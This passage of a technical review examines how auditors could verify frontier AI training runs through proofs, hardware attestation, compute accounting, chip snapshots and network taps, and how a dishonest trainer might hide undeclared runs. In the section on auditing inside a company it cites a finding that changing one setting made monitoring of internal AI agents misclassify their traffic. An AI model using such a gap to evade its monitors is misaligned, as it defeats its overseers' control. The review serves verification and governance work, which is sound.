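A trainer could also declare a smaller model than the one it trains. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that opening a single weight would expose a model that is wider than declared, because the tree of hashed weights would have the wrong shape. If the trainer ran extra steps without recording them, the network devices would count more collective operations than the record allows. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an audit of compute alone would cost $15,000 to $25,000. That is low enough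 to appeal to a regulator, but the audit covers only the declared run.

### Measurements and projections

Only one of the main cost figures comes from a measurement of training.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% more time | Measured with 7 billion weights on 8 GPUs |
| Hashing tensors during the run | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised code |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | About 90 | Estimate, with a range of 50 to 150 |
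| Proof speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumption, possibly optimistic |
| Proof of one complete step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Calculated from the two rows above |
| All the suggested checks | About $326,000 | Calculated in the same way |
| First deployable version | About 36 months | Projection |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give an overhead of 2–10% for the trainer, which consists of the first two rows and excludes the extra time for tensor parallelism.

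The figure for a complete step covers only 2,048 tokens, but Meta's batches held 16 million. Each entry in the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over every token in the batch, so checking an entry takes far longer for a full batch. Checking 4,605 entries for each of the seven matrices in every layer would take about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ constraints, over 200 times the published estimate. At the assumed speed, 1,024 GPUs would need about 68 days to prove one step, which would cost about $3.3 million. Proving ten complete steps would cost a third of a $100 million training budget. The trainer could reduce this by hashing the partial gradient from each group of chips and letting the auditor check a few groups, but errors in the other groups could go undetected.

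This also explains most of the gap between an overhead of 2–10% and one of 500,000 times. The larger figure is for systems that prove the entire computation, while the smaller one leaves out the proofs, on the assumption that the auditor will ask for only a few. Sampling 4,605 entries of a typical matrix product, instead of checking all of them, cuts the work of proving it by a factor of about 7,300. Circuits designed for the chip's arithmetic save another factor of 11 over emulating it in software. But proving a step would still take vastly longer than running it, so the design is practical only because the trainer leaves nearly all of the run unproved. Training on 2,048 tokens takes about 12 seconds of one GPU's time, and the proof would take about 7,200 hours, roughly 2 million times as long. For a full batch, the ratio would be about 60,000.

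### What remains to be solved

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the calculation of gradients in the backward pass. zkDL and Kaizen both did this for models with 10 million parameters in finite-field arithmetic, so the researchers are too broad when they write in one passage that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with at least a million parameters. Elsewhere they limit the claim to a full language model in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, which none of the three earlier systems attempted.

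The target is a proof for a language model with at least a million parameters, in which every gradient matches the GPU's result bit for bit. If this is impossible, the protocol would need a redesign. A million-parameter model fits easily on one chip, so researchers could run the test now, without waiting for any network devices.

Two other problems could hold up the whole project. One is making attention's backward pass deterministic with less than 5% overhead on long texts. Achanta's FoldAttention may already come close. The other is matching network traffic to tensors. The software that moves data between chips has no fixed public format for what it sends, and many messages contain partial sums that match no tensor in the record. The trainer could use a modified version with a documented format, or the chip vendor could add a mode that provides one.

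Solving two of the remaining problems would reduce the computation needed for proofs, and solving a third would automate the descriptions of different chips' arithmetic. Three more concern the hardware evidence: building an open network device that can hash traffic at full speed, observing traffic between chips in the same machine, and distinguishing chip faults from cheating, since even an honest trainer can't prove a step in which a chip made a mistake. The last four, mentioned earlier, are the extensions to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and several data centres, and the tool for writing specifications.

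Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their estimate of 36 months with the six to ten years needed to design and install special verification chips. The shorter estimate depends on coordinated progress across all these fields. It looks optimistic because the central proof hasn't yet worked on even a small language model.

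## Having the hardware attest what it ran

An attestation is a statement, signed by a device or program, about the software it is running. Producing an attestation takes far less computation than producing a zero-knowledge proof, and an attested program can keep a record of every step, so the auditor relies less on sampling. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody has tampered with the chip.

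### One attestation, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know what software one of the trainer's machines is running.

1. During manufacture, the chip's maker fixes a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The private key should never leave the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its low-level software) that the maker has signed. This is called secure boot. Some chips also refuse versions older than a stored number, so the trainer can't go back to firmware with known faults.
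3. The machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running value, the measurement.
4. The auditor sends a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number.
6. The auditor checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, and compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved software.

The measurement is a chain of hashes, like the log of training steps, so changing any component changes the final value. The random number stops the trainer from reusing a report that the chip signed before the trainer switched software.

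The auditor also needs to know which hash to expect. With the source code, they can build the software and hash it, provided the build always produces the same file. If the trainer supplies only the expected hash, a match shows that the machine runs the software the trainer named, but the auditor still doesn't know what that software does.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how attestation works on a current server. Intel's processor signs a report about a protected virtual machine, and NVIDIA's GPUs provide their own reports. A GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after these reports pass their checks. With one report per GPU and one per eight-GPU machine, a run on 16,384 chips would produce 18,432 reports. An ordinary computer could check them quickly, but the auditor would also need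 an inventory of the chips, because a hidden chip sends no report.

### What the signature covers

The signed measurement describes the software the machine loaded at launch. If that software includes a training program that reads its data and settings from a disk, two runs would give the same measurement even if they used different datasets or had different lengths. The measurement also leaves out code the program downloads later, unless the program records it.

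The attestation report also doesn't cover individual operations, so a chip that gets a multiplication wrong signs the same report as one that gets it right. A matching measurement can't show that the program does what the trainer claims, because approved code with a hidden fault has a valid hash too.

Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode disables NVIDIA's tools for tracing and timing GPU operations because they could leak protected data. This removes some evidence, and an auditor who wants a trace would have to get it from the training program.

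### Tying the report to a run

Many attestation designs leave room in the report for a short value chosen by the running software. A small recording program could use this to include

H( program ∥ data root ∥ starting state ∥ final state ∥ r )

where the first four items are hashes and r is the auditor's random number. The recorder would load the exported graph of the training step, hash each batch as it passed the batch to the chips, and hash the state at intervals. If the trainer had declared one dataset and used another, the data root in the report would not match the one published before the run.

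*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a similar chain, in which hardware keys sign the loaded software and a session key signs the data and code that follow. It names Mithril Security and EQTY Lab as companies working on records of this kind.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a platform that trains a model on the dataset and settings an engineer submits, then signs a record of the hashes with an ordinary software signature. This works if the auditor trusts whoever runs the platform. A trainer running its own platform could alter the signing software, but a hardware report would reveal this. Hardware protection could also replace the scrambled code that Liu and Sharma use to hide their recorder's keys.

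An attested recorder would be particularly useful for runs whose graph changes. It could log each choice of expert and each attempt in reinforcement learning as it happened, without anyone having to reproduce the arithmetic. It could also fetch a web page itself and sign what it received, making it an oracle of the kind Allen and colleagues describe.

All this depends on isolating the recorder from the trainer's code. If both run in the same virtual machine with full privileges, the trainer's code could change a batch after the recorder has hashed it. Moving more of the training software into the protected part would prevent this but give the auditor more code to inspect. An exported graph without custom calls is probably the easiest to check.

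The trainer could also discard a report it didn't like. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and co-authors, proposes a certificate for every workload, with a declaration of whether the workload is training and which memory locations hold the weights and data. Even then, the auditor needs separate checks for deleted or hidden certificates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests storing a record of the graphs in protected memory that keeps its contents when the power goes off, so the trainer couldn't erase an entry by restarting the chip. Making such memory reliable still needs research.

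Attestation also works well alongside replay. AFTUNE (Jin et al., 2026), which Xia and colleagues mention, combines protected hardware with re-running samples. Replay might expose a tampered recorder, while the recorder covers the isolated steps that random replay usually misses.

### What confidential training costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, trained models on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, with and without protection. They measured only performance and assumed the protection was secure.

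| Model and number format | Ordinary step | Protected step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The headline figure of 10–13% leaves out the 8-bit run. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily accept extra costs of about 1–2%, rising to 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. By that estimate, even 11% is more than twice what developers would accept to satisfy a regulation.

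The arithmetic was no slower. Asad and Grunseid attribute all the extra time to collectives, which are slower because the GPUs encrypt everything they send each other. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of about 16%, although the paper gives it as 10%.

Confidential mode also blocks multicast, which lets the switch between GPUs send the same data to several of them at once. The repeatable collectives that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured use an NVIDIA method that appears to need multicast. A trainer who wanted both attestation and exact replay might therefore need another repeatable method. Nobody has published the overhead of doing both.

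Confidential mode would probably slow a training run more when the run spans many machines. Network cards normally read a GPU's memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the main processor at each end. The encrypted path between processor and GPU carried about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without encryption.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across machines, but a rough calculation suggests that the total overhead could easily exceed 13%, even if some of the communication overlaps with computation. In Meta's 128-chip layout for Llama 3.1 405B, each chip held about 3.2 billion weights. Sending the gradients and new weights once per step, at 2 bytes each, means each chip sends about 12.7 gigabytes. This would take 1.3 to 3.6 seconds of a 5-second step, before counting the data each chip receives. A new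 standard called TDISP would remove the detour by bringing the network card inside the protected area, once GPUs and network cards support it.

### Clusters with several kinds of chip

An auditor can learn little from these measurements about AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend. For each type, the auditor has to find out whether every chip has its own key, which software the measurement includes, whether the protection extends to the links between chips, and who publishes the expected values. A report from the server's main processor isn't enough, because the accelerator could be running unmeasured firmware.

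If only some of the chips can attest, the evidence covers only what those chips computed and what they exchanged with the others. Suppose a model is split into 16 stages and the last four run on chips without attestation. A recorder on the other chips could sign the tensors sent to those four stages and the gradients that came back, but it couldn't show how the four stages computed the gradients. The auditor could check this by re-running the four stages for a sample of steps, using the recorded tensors and the weights of those stages.

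The gap is harder to close if the unattested chips hold a whole copy of the model, because the gradient they add to the shared sum could come from undeclared data. The trainer would have to commit to that copy's batches so that the auditor could replay some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, suggest that checks from outside the chip might cover hardware without built-in security, but they say it is an open question whether these would always work.

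### The trainer holds the machine

Cloud customers use confidential computing to protect their work from the operator of a rented machine. In an audit, the operator is often the party under suspicion, and it has unsupervised physical access to thousands of machines for months. People with such access have broken this kind of protection. *OVIG* calls hardware attestation an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

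One stolen key could sign any number of false reports, so the auditor should tie each key to a particular chip in the inventory and investigate any key that appears in two places. Surprise inspections would make tampering riskier, and random replay would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the keys. These measures may be enough for a company that has much to lose from being caught, but they may not be enough for a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand well-resourced states.

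The auditor also has to trust the vendor. Anyone who controls the vendor's signing key could issue certificates for imaginary chips or approve altered firmware. A national regulator might accept that risk for a vendor under its jurisdiction, but in a treaty China is unlikely to rely on NVIDIA's signature, and the United States is unlikely to rely on Huawei's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard this dependence on a handful of vendors as a serious weakness for international verification.

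Inspecting the chips wouldn't fully solve the problem. A survey by Ilhan and co-authors, cited in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), concluded that no single check of a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A flaw in the silicon also can't be patched once the chip is installed.

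### Hardware designed for verification

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would pair an AI chip with a separate guarantee processor that monitors it, and enclose both to protect them from tampering. Anyone could inspect the guarantee processor's design, and changing its rules would require approval from several parties named in advance. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so the auditor wouldn't have to trust the AI chip's own records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the resulting records might show, for example, whether a trainer used reinforcement learning.

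*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. A cheaper option is to reuse the counters that NVIDIA's H100 already has for arithmetic operations and memory accesses. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a dishonest trainer, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

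Engineers could build the guarantee processor into new chips or add it to existing machines, for example by replacing the network card. It could also sit in a spare slot and read the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's current confidential mode blocks that access.

In *Guaranteeable Memory*, Petrie proposes putting a small open-source chip underneath the stacks of memory beside the main processor. The chip would observe traffic to and from memory, and could attest to the instructions the GPU received or check random parts of the computation. Because the memory follows an industry standard, one design could work with several vendors' processors. The chip would also be hard to remove without damage. However, it could observe only what reaches memory, so it would miss the intermediate results of fused kernels, including most of the attention calculation.

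Enclosures can be tamper-evident, meaning they show that someone has opened them, or they can permanently disable the chip when someone tries to open them. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper-evident enclosures sufficient for claims about past work. A promise about future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip, since a trainer willing to break the promise openly wouldn't mind leaving traces. Ansari also argues for tamper-evident hardware and compares it with how nuclear inspectors work.

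Seals would make repairs awkward. Meta's figures imply that known or suspected hardware faults interrupted Llama 3's training about six times a day. If even a tenth of these interruptions required opening an enclosure, an inspector would have to witness a repair and reseal the machine roughly every two days.

Another approach relies on guarded premises for trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system of off-the-shelf parts, with guards and inspectors to ensure it is wired correctly. Cankaya and colleagues describe a device that hashes a data centre's outside traffic without any processor that both sides must trust. Passive splitters in the optical cables let each side check what the other's equipment is doing.

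### When the hardware could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), among the more optimistic sources, expects that special-purpose devices could make data centres verifiable within a few years. The forum post *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* concludes that changes to NVIDIA's main chips could arrive in 2028 at the earliest, with the Feynman generation. The table compares these with other estimates.

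| Hardware | Estimate | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration device for hashing outside traffic | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| One flexHEG design for existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Special-purpose devices in data centres | A few years, with serious effort | *Verification for International AI Governance* |
| Changes to NVIDIA's main chip | 2028 at the earliest | *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* |
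| FlexHEGs built into new chips | 3.7–7.9 years until they displace older chips | Petrie and Aarne |
| Metering of operations on the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Aarne and co-authors, cited by Ansari |
| Custom verification chips | 6–10 years | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |

The estimates differ in large part because they end at different stages. The shortest end with a working prototype. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cover the whole process from the first specification to certification and installation across whole clusters, and expect open designs to take even longer because countries would have to agree on them. Their proposal competes with custom chips, so they have some reason to emphasise the delay, but the other two estimates that include widespread use overlap with theirs. Petrie's memory chip would probably take about as long, since it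 has to be installed during manufacture.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres. Built-in hardware can't meet that goal. They estimate that if a manufacturer started in late 2026, its new chips would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Until then, auditors would have to rely on software, firmware and devices added to existing machines. Ansari adds that governments can demand changes to chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them, and that this period may end before the hardware is ready.

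## Finding computation that the record leaves out

Hashes, replays and proofs apply only to runs that the trainer has declared, so even a perfect record can't rule out an undeclared run. An auditor looking for one has to start from the chips and find out what they were doing.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work that a trainer's chips could have done with the work it declared. The following figures are an illustration and don't describe any real company. A cluster of 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, runs for 90 days. At peak speed, it could do

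16,384 × 989 × 10¹² × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.26 × 10²⁶ operations

The trainer declares one run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of the cluster's maximum. Large runs stay well below peak speed, so most of the other 70% isn't suspicious. But if the trainer could have reached 40%, the cluster could have done about 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves 1.2 × 10²⁵ unexplained. That is more than the EU threshold, so it would be enough to train a second large model.

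The result depends heavily on the 40% utilisation figure. At 38%, the gap would be just under 10²⁵ operations. Baker and co-authors write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The same error in utilisation hides more computation in a larger cluster. With 100,000 of these chips, an error of 1.3 percentage points over 90 days could hide 10²⁵ operations.

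A gap can also be innocent. Chips stand idle during repairs, and staff use them for experiments and tests. If the trainer repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, its chips did about 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations for a run that needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ without repetition. The repeated work would account for the gap if the 40% figure includes it, but not if that figure counts each operation only once. Engineers use both measures, and an auditor who confused them could miss a hidden run or accuse an honest trainer.

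To narrow the gap, the auditor can assume that the trainer ran its declared work efficiently and convert that work into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

At 40% utilisation, the declared run accounts for 26.7 million of the 35.4 million chip-hours in the illustration. Electricity meters on the servers could show whether the chips were active for the other 8.7 million. However, an honest trainer with slower software would fail this test. At 30% utilisation, the declared run would keep the chips busy for the whole 90 days, but the trainer would appear to be hiding a quarter of that time. Baker and co-authors suggest giving such trainers technical help to reach the assumed efficiency.

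The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. This is difficult because power use also depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and how much data moves to and from memory. A third approach is to compare how power use changes over time with the pattern the declared work should produce, much as Kimpson did with the current drawn by one GPU.

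All three approaches leave a margin of error, so compute accounting works best for rules where a small amount of undeclared computation does little harm. A trainer could also exaggerate how much computation its declared work needed. The auditor should therefore count the operations from the specification and re-run samples rather than accept the trainer's totals.

### Snapshots from randomly chosen chips

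Under Shavit's 2023 scheme, inspectors would look for traces of the hidden run itself. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the chip, copy those weights to the trainer's storage, and save a hash of them where the trainer can't change it. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random selection of chips. For each hash, the trainer would have to provide the matching weights and a record of the training that produced them. Governments would track chips from the factory to their owners so that inspectors could choose from a complete list.

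Inspectors don't need to visit many chips. If a trainer owns 100,000 and secretly uses 1,000 of them, the chance that 500 random inspections (0.5% of the chips) miss all 1,000 is about

(1 − 1,000/100,000)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The inspections therefore find at least one of the chips about 99.3% of the time.

But an inspected chip is useful only if it saved a snapshot during the hidden run. In one of Shavit's examples, each chip saves one every ten days on average. The chance that a chip has saved at least one after t days is then

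1 − e^(−t/10)

This is 95% after 30 days, which lowers the chance of finding the run only slightly, to 99.2%. For a 5-day run it is 39%, and the chance of finding the run falls to 86%. However, 1,000 chips would need more than nine months to do 10²⁵ operations at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3. Using fewer chips for longer raises the trainer's chance of escape by less than 5%, by Shavit's calculation, because the inspectors keep coming back.

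He also estimates how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, they would have to check about 232,000 of the world's 10 million chips each year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the system might now need about twice as many inspectors.

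These calculations depend on assumptions that are much harder to satisfy than the sampling itself:

- The list of chips must be complete. If the 1,000 chips were in an unlisted warehouse, inspecting every chip on the list would not find them.
- The firmware must save snapshots whenever the chip trains a model, and inspectors must be able to tell if someone has tampered with it. There is no simple way to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Until there is, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would not cover them.
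- The auditor must be able to recognise an invented training record. This is harder than in proof-of-learning, because the trainer knows the real history of the weights and can use it to prepare a false one. Shavit leaves the problem open.
- The run must continue well past the legal limit, since a snapshot from before that point doesn't show a violation. The guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit used in the calculation, so an auditor who wants to catch runs of 10²⁵ operations should calculate with 5 × 10²⁴.

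The scheme is still attractive because if the auditor has even one snapshot from a hidden run, the trainer has to explain where those particular weights came from. A gap in the chip-hours is less specific and can have many explanations.

### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

A hidden run is less useful to the trainer if its results can't leave the data centre. In the 2026 design by Cankaya and colleagues, a device on every cable out of the data centre hashes the contents of all traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the trainer keeps the traffic. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the trainer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where both sides can check whether the declared work produced it. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

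Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the trainer a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the trainer can confirm that only hashes leave. The device overwrites parts of each message that could carry hidden information, such as arbitrary connection numbers, with random values. The trainer and the auditor each commit to a random number before revealing it, and the device combines the two, so neither side can control the result. Both can check that the device used it. The device sends messages on a fixed schedule so their timing reveals little.

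This restricts the export of results but doesn't prevent the computation. A trainer could keep a secretly trained model inside the cluster, use it there, and send out only a short answer. Cankaya and colleagues also do not restrict hidden information entering the cluster, and they assume that guards can rule out any other connection. They have not yet tested the whole design on real hardware. A first demonstration would need only the device, one server to run a model, and another for verification.

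### Taps on the links inside a cluster

The auditor could look for undeclared computation by placing network taps on the links between the trainer's machines. The specification gives the size of every collective operation in a training step, so a second run should produce traffic beyond what the declared run would generate.

Baker and co-authors consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual chips, which carry terabytes per second and in some cases use proprietary designs. Links between machines carry around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards, but a tap there misses any work that stays inside one machine. Missing that work may be acceptable for large runs, because a single machine with eight of Meta's chips would take about 99 years to do 10²⁵ operations.

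A link at 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte disk in 10 seconds, so the tap has to hash the traffic or keep only random samples. The auditor then has to work out which messages belong to the declared run. Nobody has solved this problem, which is also an obstacle to the proofs that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

Even if that problem were solved, the auditor would still have to show that the cluster ran only the declared program. Baker and co-authors also call this "an unsolved problem". The auditor could predict the messages from the specification or reconstruct the program from the messages. Prediction seems more promising for dense pre-training, where nearly the same exchanges repeat at every step. It would be harder for mixture-of-experts models, whose traffic varies with the router's choices. Encryption is another obstacle, because the confidential mode used for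 attestation encrypts traffic between chips. The auditor would need the keys, or the trainer would have to turn that mode off.

A simpler check tests whether the cluster's memory has room for a second model. The taps would send the cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory, then read it back. If the cluster returned all of it, little space would have been left for anything else at that moment. But the declared run would have to stop during each test, so frequent tests would be expensive.

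### Clusters limited to reproducible inference

Some clusters are used only for inference, which means running finished models. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting these clusters' connections so that they can serve users but can't take part in a large training run. In one example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. On their own, 128 of Meta's chips would need over six years to do 10²⁵ operations.

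By a rough calculation, this limit could make training across several groups much slower. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes 4 bytes, the group needs to send about 1 megabyte per second. At that rate, sending one set of gradients for a model with 405 billion weights would take about nine days, while Meta's cluster completed a whole training step in about five seconds. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for distributed training could make such limits less effective, so regulators would have to review the limits regularly.

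The limit doesn't show which model the cluster ran. To check that, the auditor could re-run a sample of the cluster's answers. Cankaya and colleagues would have the operator log the random seeds, the software version, how the work was divided among chips, and which requests the cluster processed together. An auditor with identical hardware should then get exactly the same answers. They cite software that DeepSeek released in 2026 as a sign that this can work for a large commercial model with little loss of speed.

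Exact replay would also fix the largest weakness in their design for outside traffic. Any variation that the auditor can't reproduce gives the trainer a way to hide information in ordinary answers. They estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second in the worst case. At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B could leave the data centre in under two days.

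These restrictions are useful only for clusters that have no permission to train. They also don't completely separate inference from training, because reinforcement learning needs large amounts of generated text, which an inference cluster could produce for a hidden run elsewhere. Replay would show that the permitted model generated the text, but the auditor would still have to ask who received it and why.

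### Runs spread over several sites

A hidden run might be split across several data centres so that each site's share looks too small to matter. If ten sites each have 10²⁴ unexplained operations, the total is enough for a run at the EU threshold. An auditor should therefore add up the unexplained operations across all sites that could have worked together, including those of different companies.

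Random inspections can also miss a run that is split among several companies. If ten companies each contribute 100 chips to a run, inspecting 0.5% of one company's chips finds the run 39% of the time, while inspecting 0.5% at all ten finds it 99.3% of the time. Shavit suggests treating all owners as a single pool, although this requires many more inspections.

Scher and Thiergart argue that auditors should mainly track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They warn that even sites with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring, because several could combine to train one large model. If a company declares a run across several sites, its record should also identify the gradients that pass between them. Devices at the edge of each site would hash this traffic, and the auditor could check that the records from both ends match.

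### Chips that nobody has registered

Accounting, snapshots and taps can cover only chips the auditor knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how easily someone could find a hidden facility from outside. The table shows their findings and how long each facility would take to reach the EU threshold at the speed Meta reported.

| Chips (equivalent to NVIDIA's H100) | Power | Visible signs | Time to do 10²⁵ operations |
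|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling equipment | 29 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 9.5 months |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

In one test of satellite images, a classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A facility at the edge of what satellites can reliably find could cross the EU threshold in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten think a deliberately hidden site with as many as 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out. A site with 100,000 chips could cross the threshold in three days.

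Sales records provide another way to search. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. New chips should be easier to track, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. But a register of new chips wouldn't show where the missing older ones are.

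A regulator investigating one company has an easier task than inspectors enforcing a treaty. It can compare the company's list of chips with purchase records, electricity bills and cloud contracts, but it would struggle to rule out chips held by a partner or rented abroad.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Baker and co-authors propose six layers of verification, each of which would ideally be able to detect a violation without the others:

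| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Trust in the chip and its maker |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | No complete method for interpreting the traffic |
| Sensors, with replay of declared work | Estimates of total computation | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from people who know about a violation | A small, loyal group may stay silent |
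| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what people say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence that doesn't need the trainer's cooperation | Hard for other parties to check |

If three methods each miss a hidden run 30% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But their failures will often be related. If meters, taps and snapshots all rely on the same list of sites, they all miss chips in an unlisted warehouse, and combining them doesn't help. People who bought the chips, wired the building or worked on the model might still reveal the run. Meta's report on Llama 3 names 529 contributors, and many technicians and suppliers probably also knew about the project.

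Baker and co-authors suggest that employees regularly visit an office secured by the auditor. A visit to report a violation would then not stand out. The auditor could also ask employees to check the parts of the company's declaration that they know about. An engineer who doesn't know about a secret run might still notice that the declaration gives the wrong number of chips in their building.

A trainer that wants to hide a run will look for the weakest part of the system. Better replay of declared runs would therefore add little protection if trainers could still easily use unregistered chips. Baker and co-authors expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. They also warn that these human sources may become less reliable as AI systems take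 over more of the engineering and fewer people need to know about a run.

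## Conducting an audit inside a company's cluster

Nearly every check described so far requires the trainer to give an auditor access. To replay a step, the auditor needs the specification, a state, a batch and usually the same type of chip. All of these are in buildings that also hold the trainer's secrets, so the terms of access largely determine what an audit can prove.

### What stands in the way

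A run's specification gives the size of every matrix, the optimiser's settings and the order of the data. A competitor who had it could skip many expensive experiments. Kernels are often secret too, and an exact replay has to use the trainer's own kernels. An auditor who has a precise description of the chip's arithmetic can test a kernel without reading it, by recomputing a few of the numbers it outputs.

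Large companies often write their own scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. Its log shows which jobs ran where, but the company controls the labels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a comparable weakness when it tested how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors would probably have missed it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A trainer could similarly mislabel a training job, so the auditor should compare the scheduler's log with data from electricity meters and network equipment.

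Some companies train on chips they design themselves, such as Google's TPUs. An auditor may be unable to buy these chips and would then have to use the company's machines.

Training data may include text that a publisher licensed on condition that nobody else sees it, or personal information that privacy law protects. Replay on the trainer's premises causes the fewest difficulties, because the documents stay where they are and the auditor can work mostly with hashes. But the auditor still has to read some of the data to check whether it fits the trainer's description.

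Many trainers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, but usually not what code they ran. An auditor can still use the provider's bills to rule out some large runs. H100s running at their peak 16-bit speed need 2.8 million chip-hours to do 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, so a customer billed for 2 million can't have reached it on those chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit falls to 1.4 million for 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. For a larger bill, the auditor needs the customer's records and the provider's permission to inspect the machines.

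### Four kinds of access

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What the trainer risks | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on site under supervision | The specification and the chosen states and batches | Inspectors learn how the model works | The chosen steps are genuine, if the auditor can trust the machines |
| Replay in a neutral sealed cluster | Only the results | Weights, data and code leave the building | The chosen steps are genuine, without trusting the trainer's machines |
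| Hashes only, with later challenges | Hashes and their times of arrival | Very little until a challenge | The record hasn't changed since the deposit |
| Documents and interviews | Invoices, logs and what staff say | Embarrassing findings and leaks | Contradictions and rough limits on compute |

Other fields already use supervised on-site access. Charnock and colleagues cite patent disputes, in which experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. The machine is the weak point in a replay, because a dishonest trainer could program it to return the recorded hash without doing the arithmetic. The auditor should therefore start the machines from software they have checked and recompute some of the numbers on their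 own computer.

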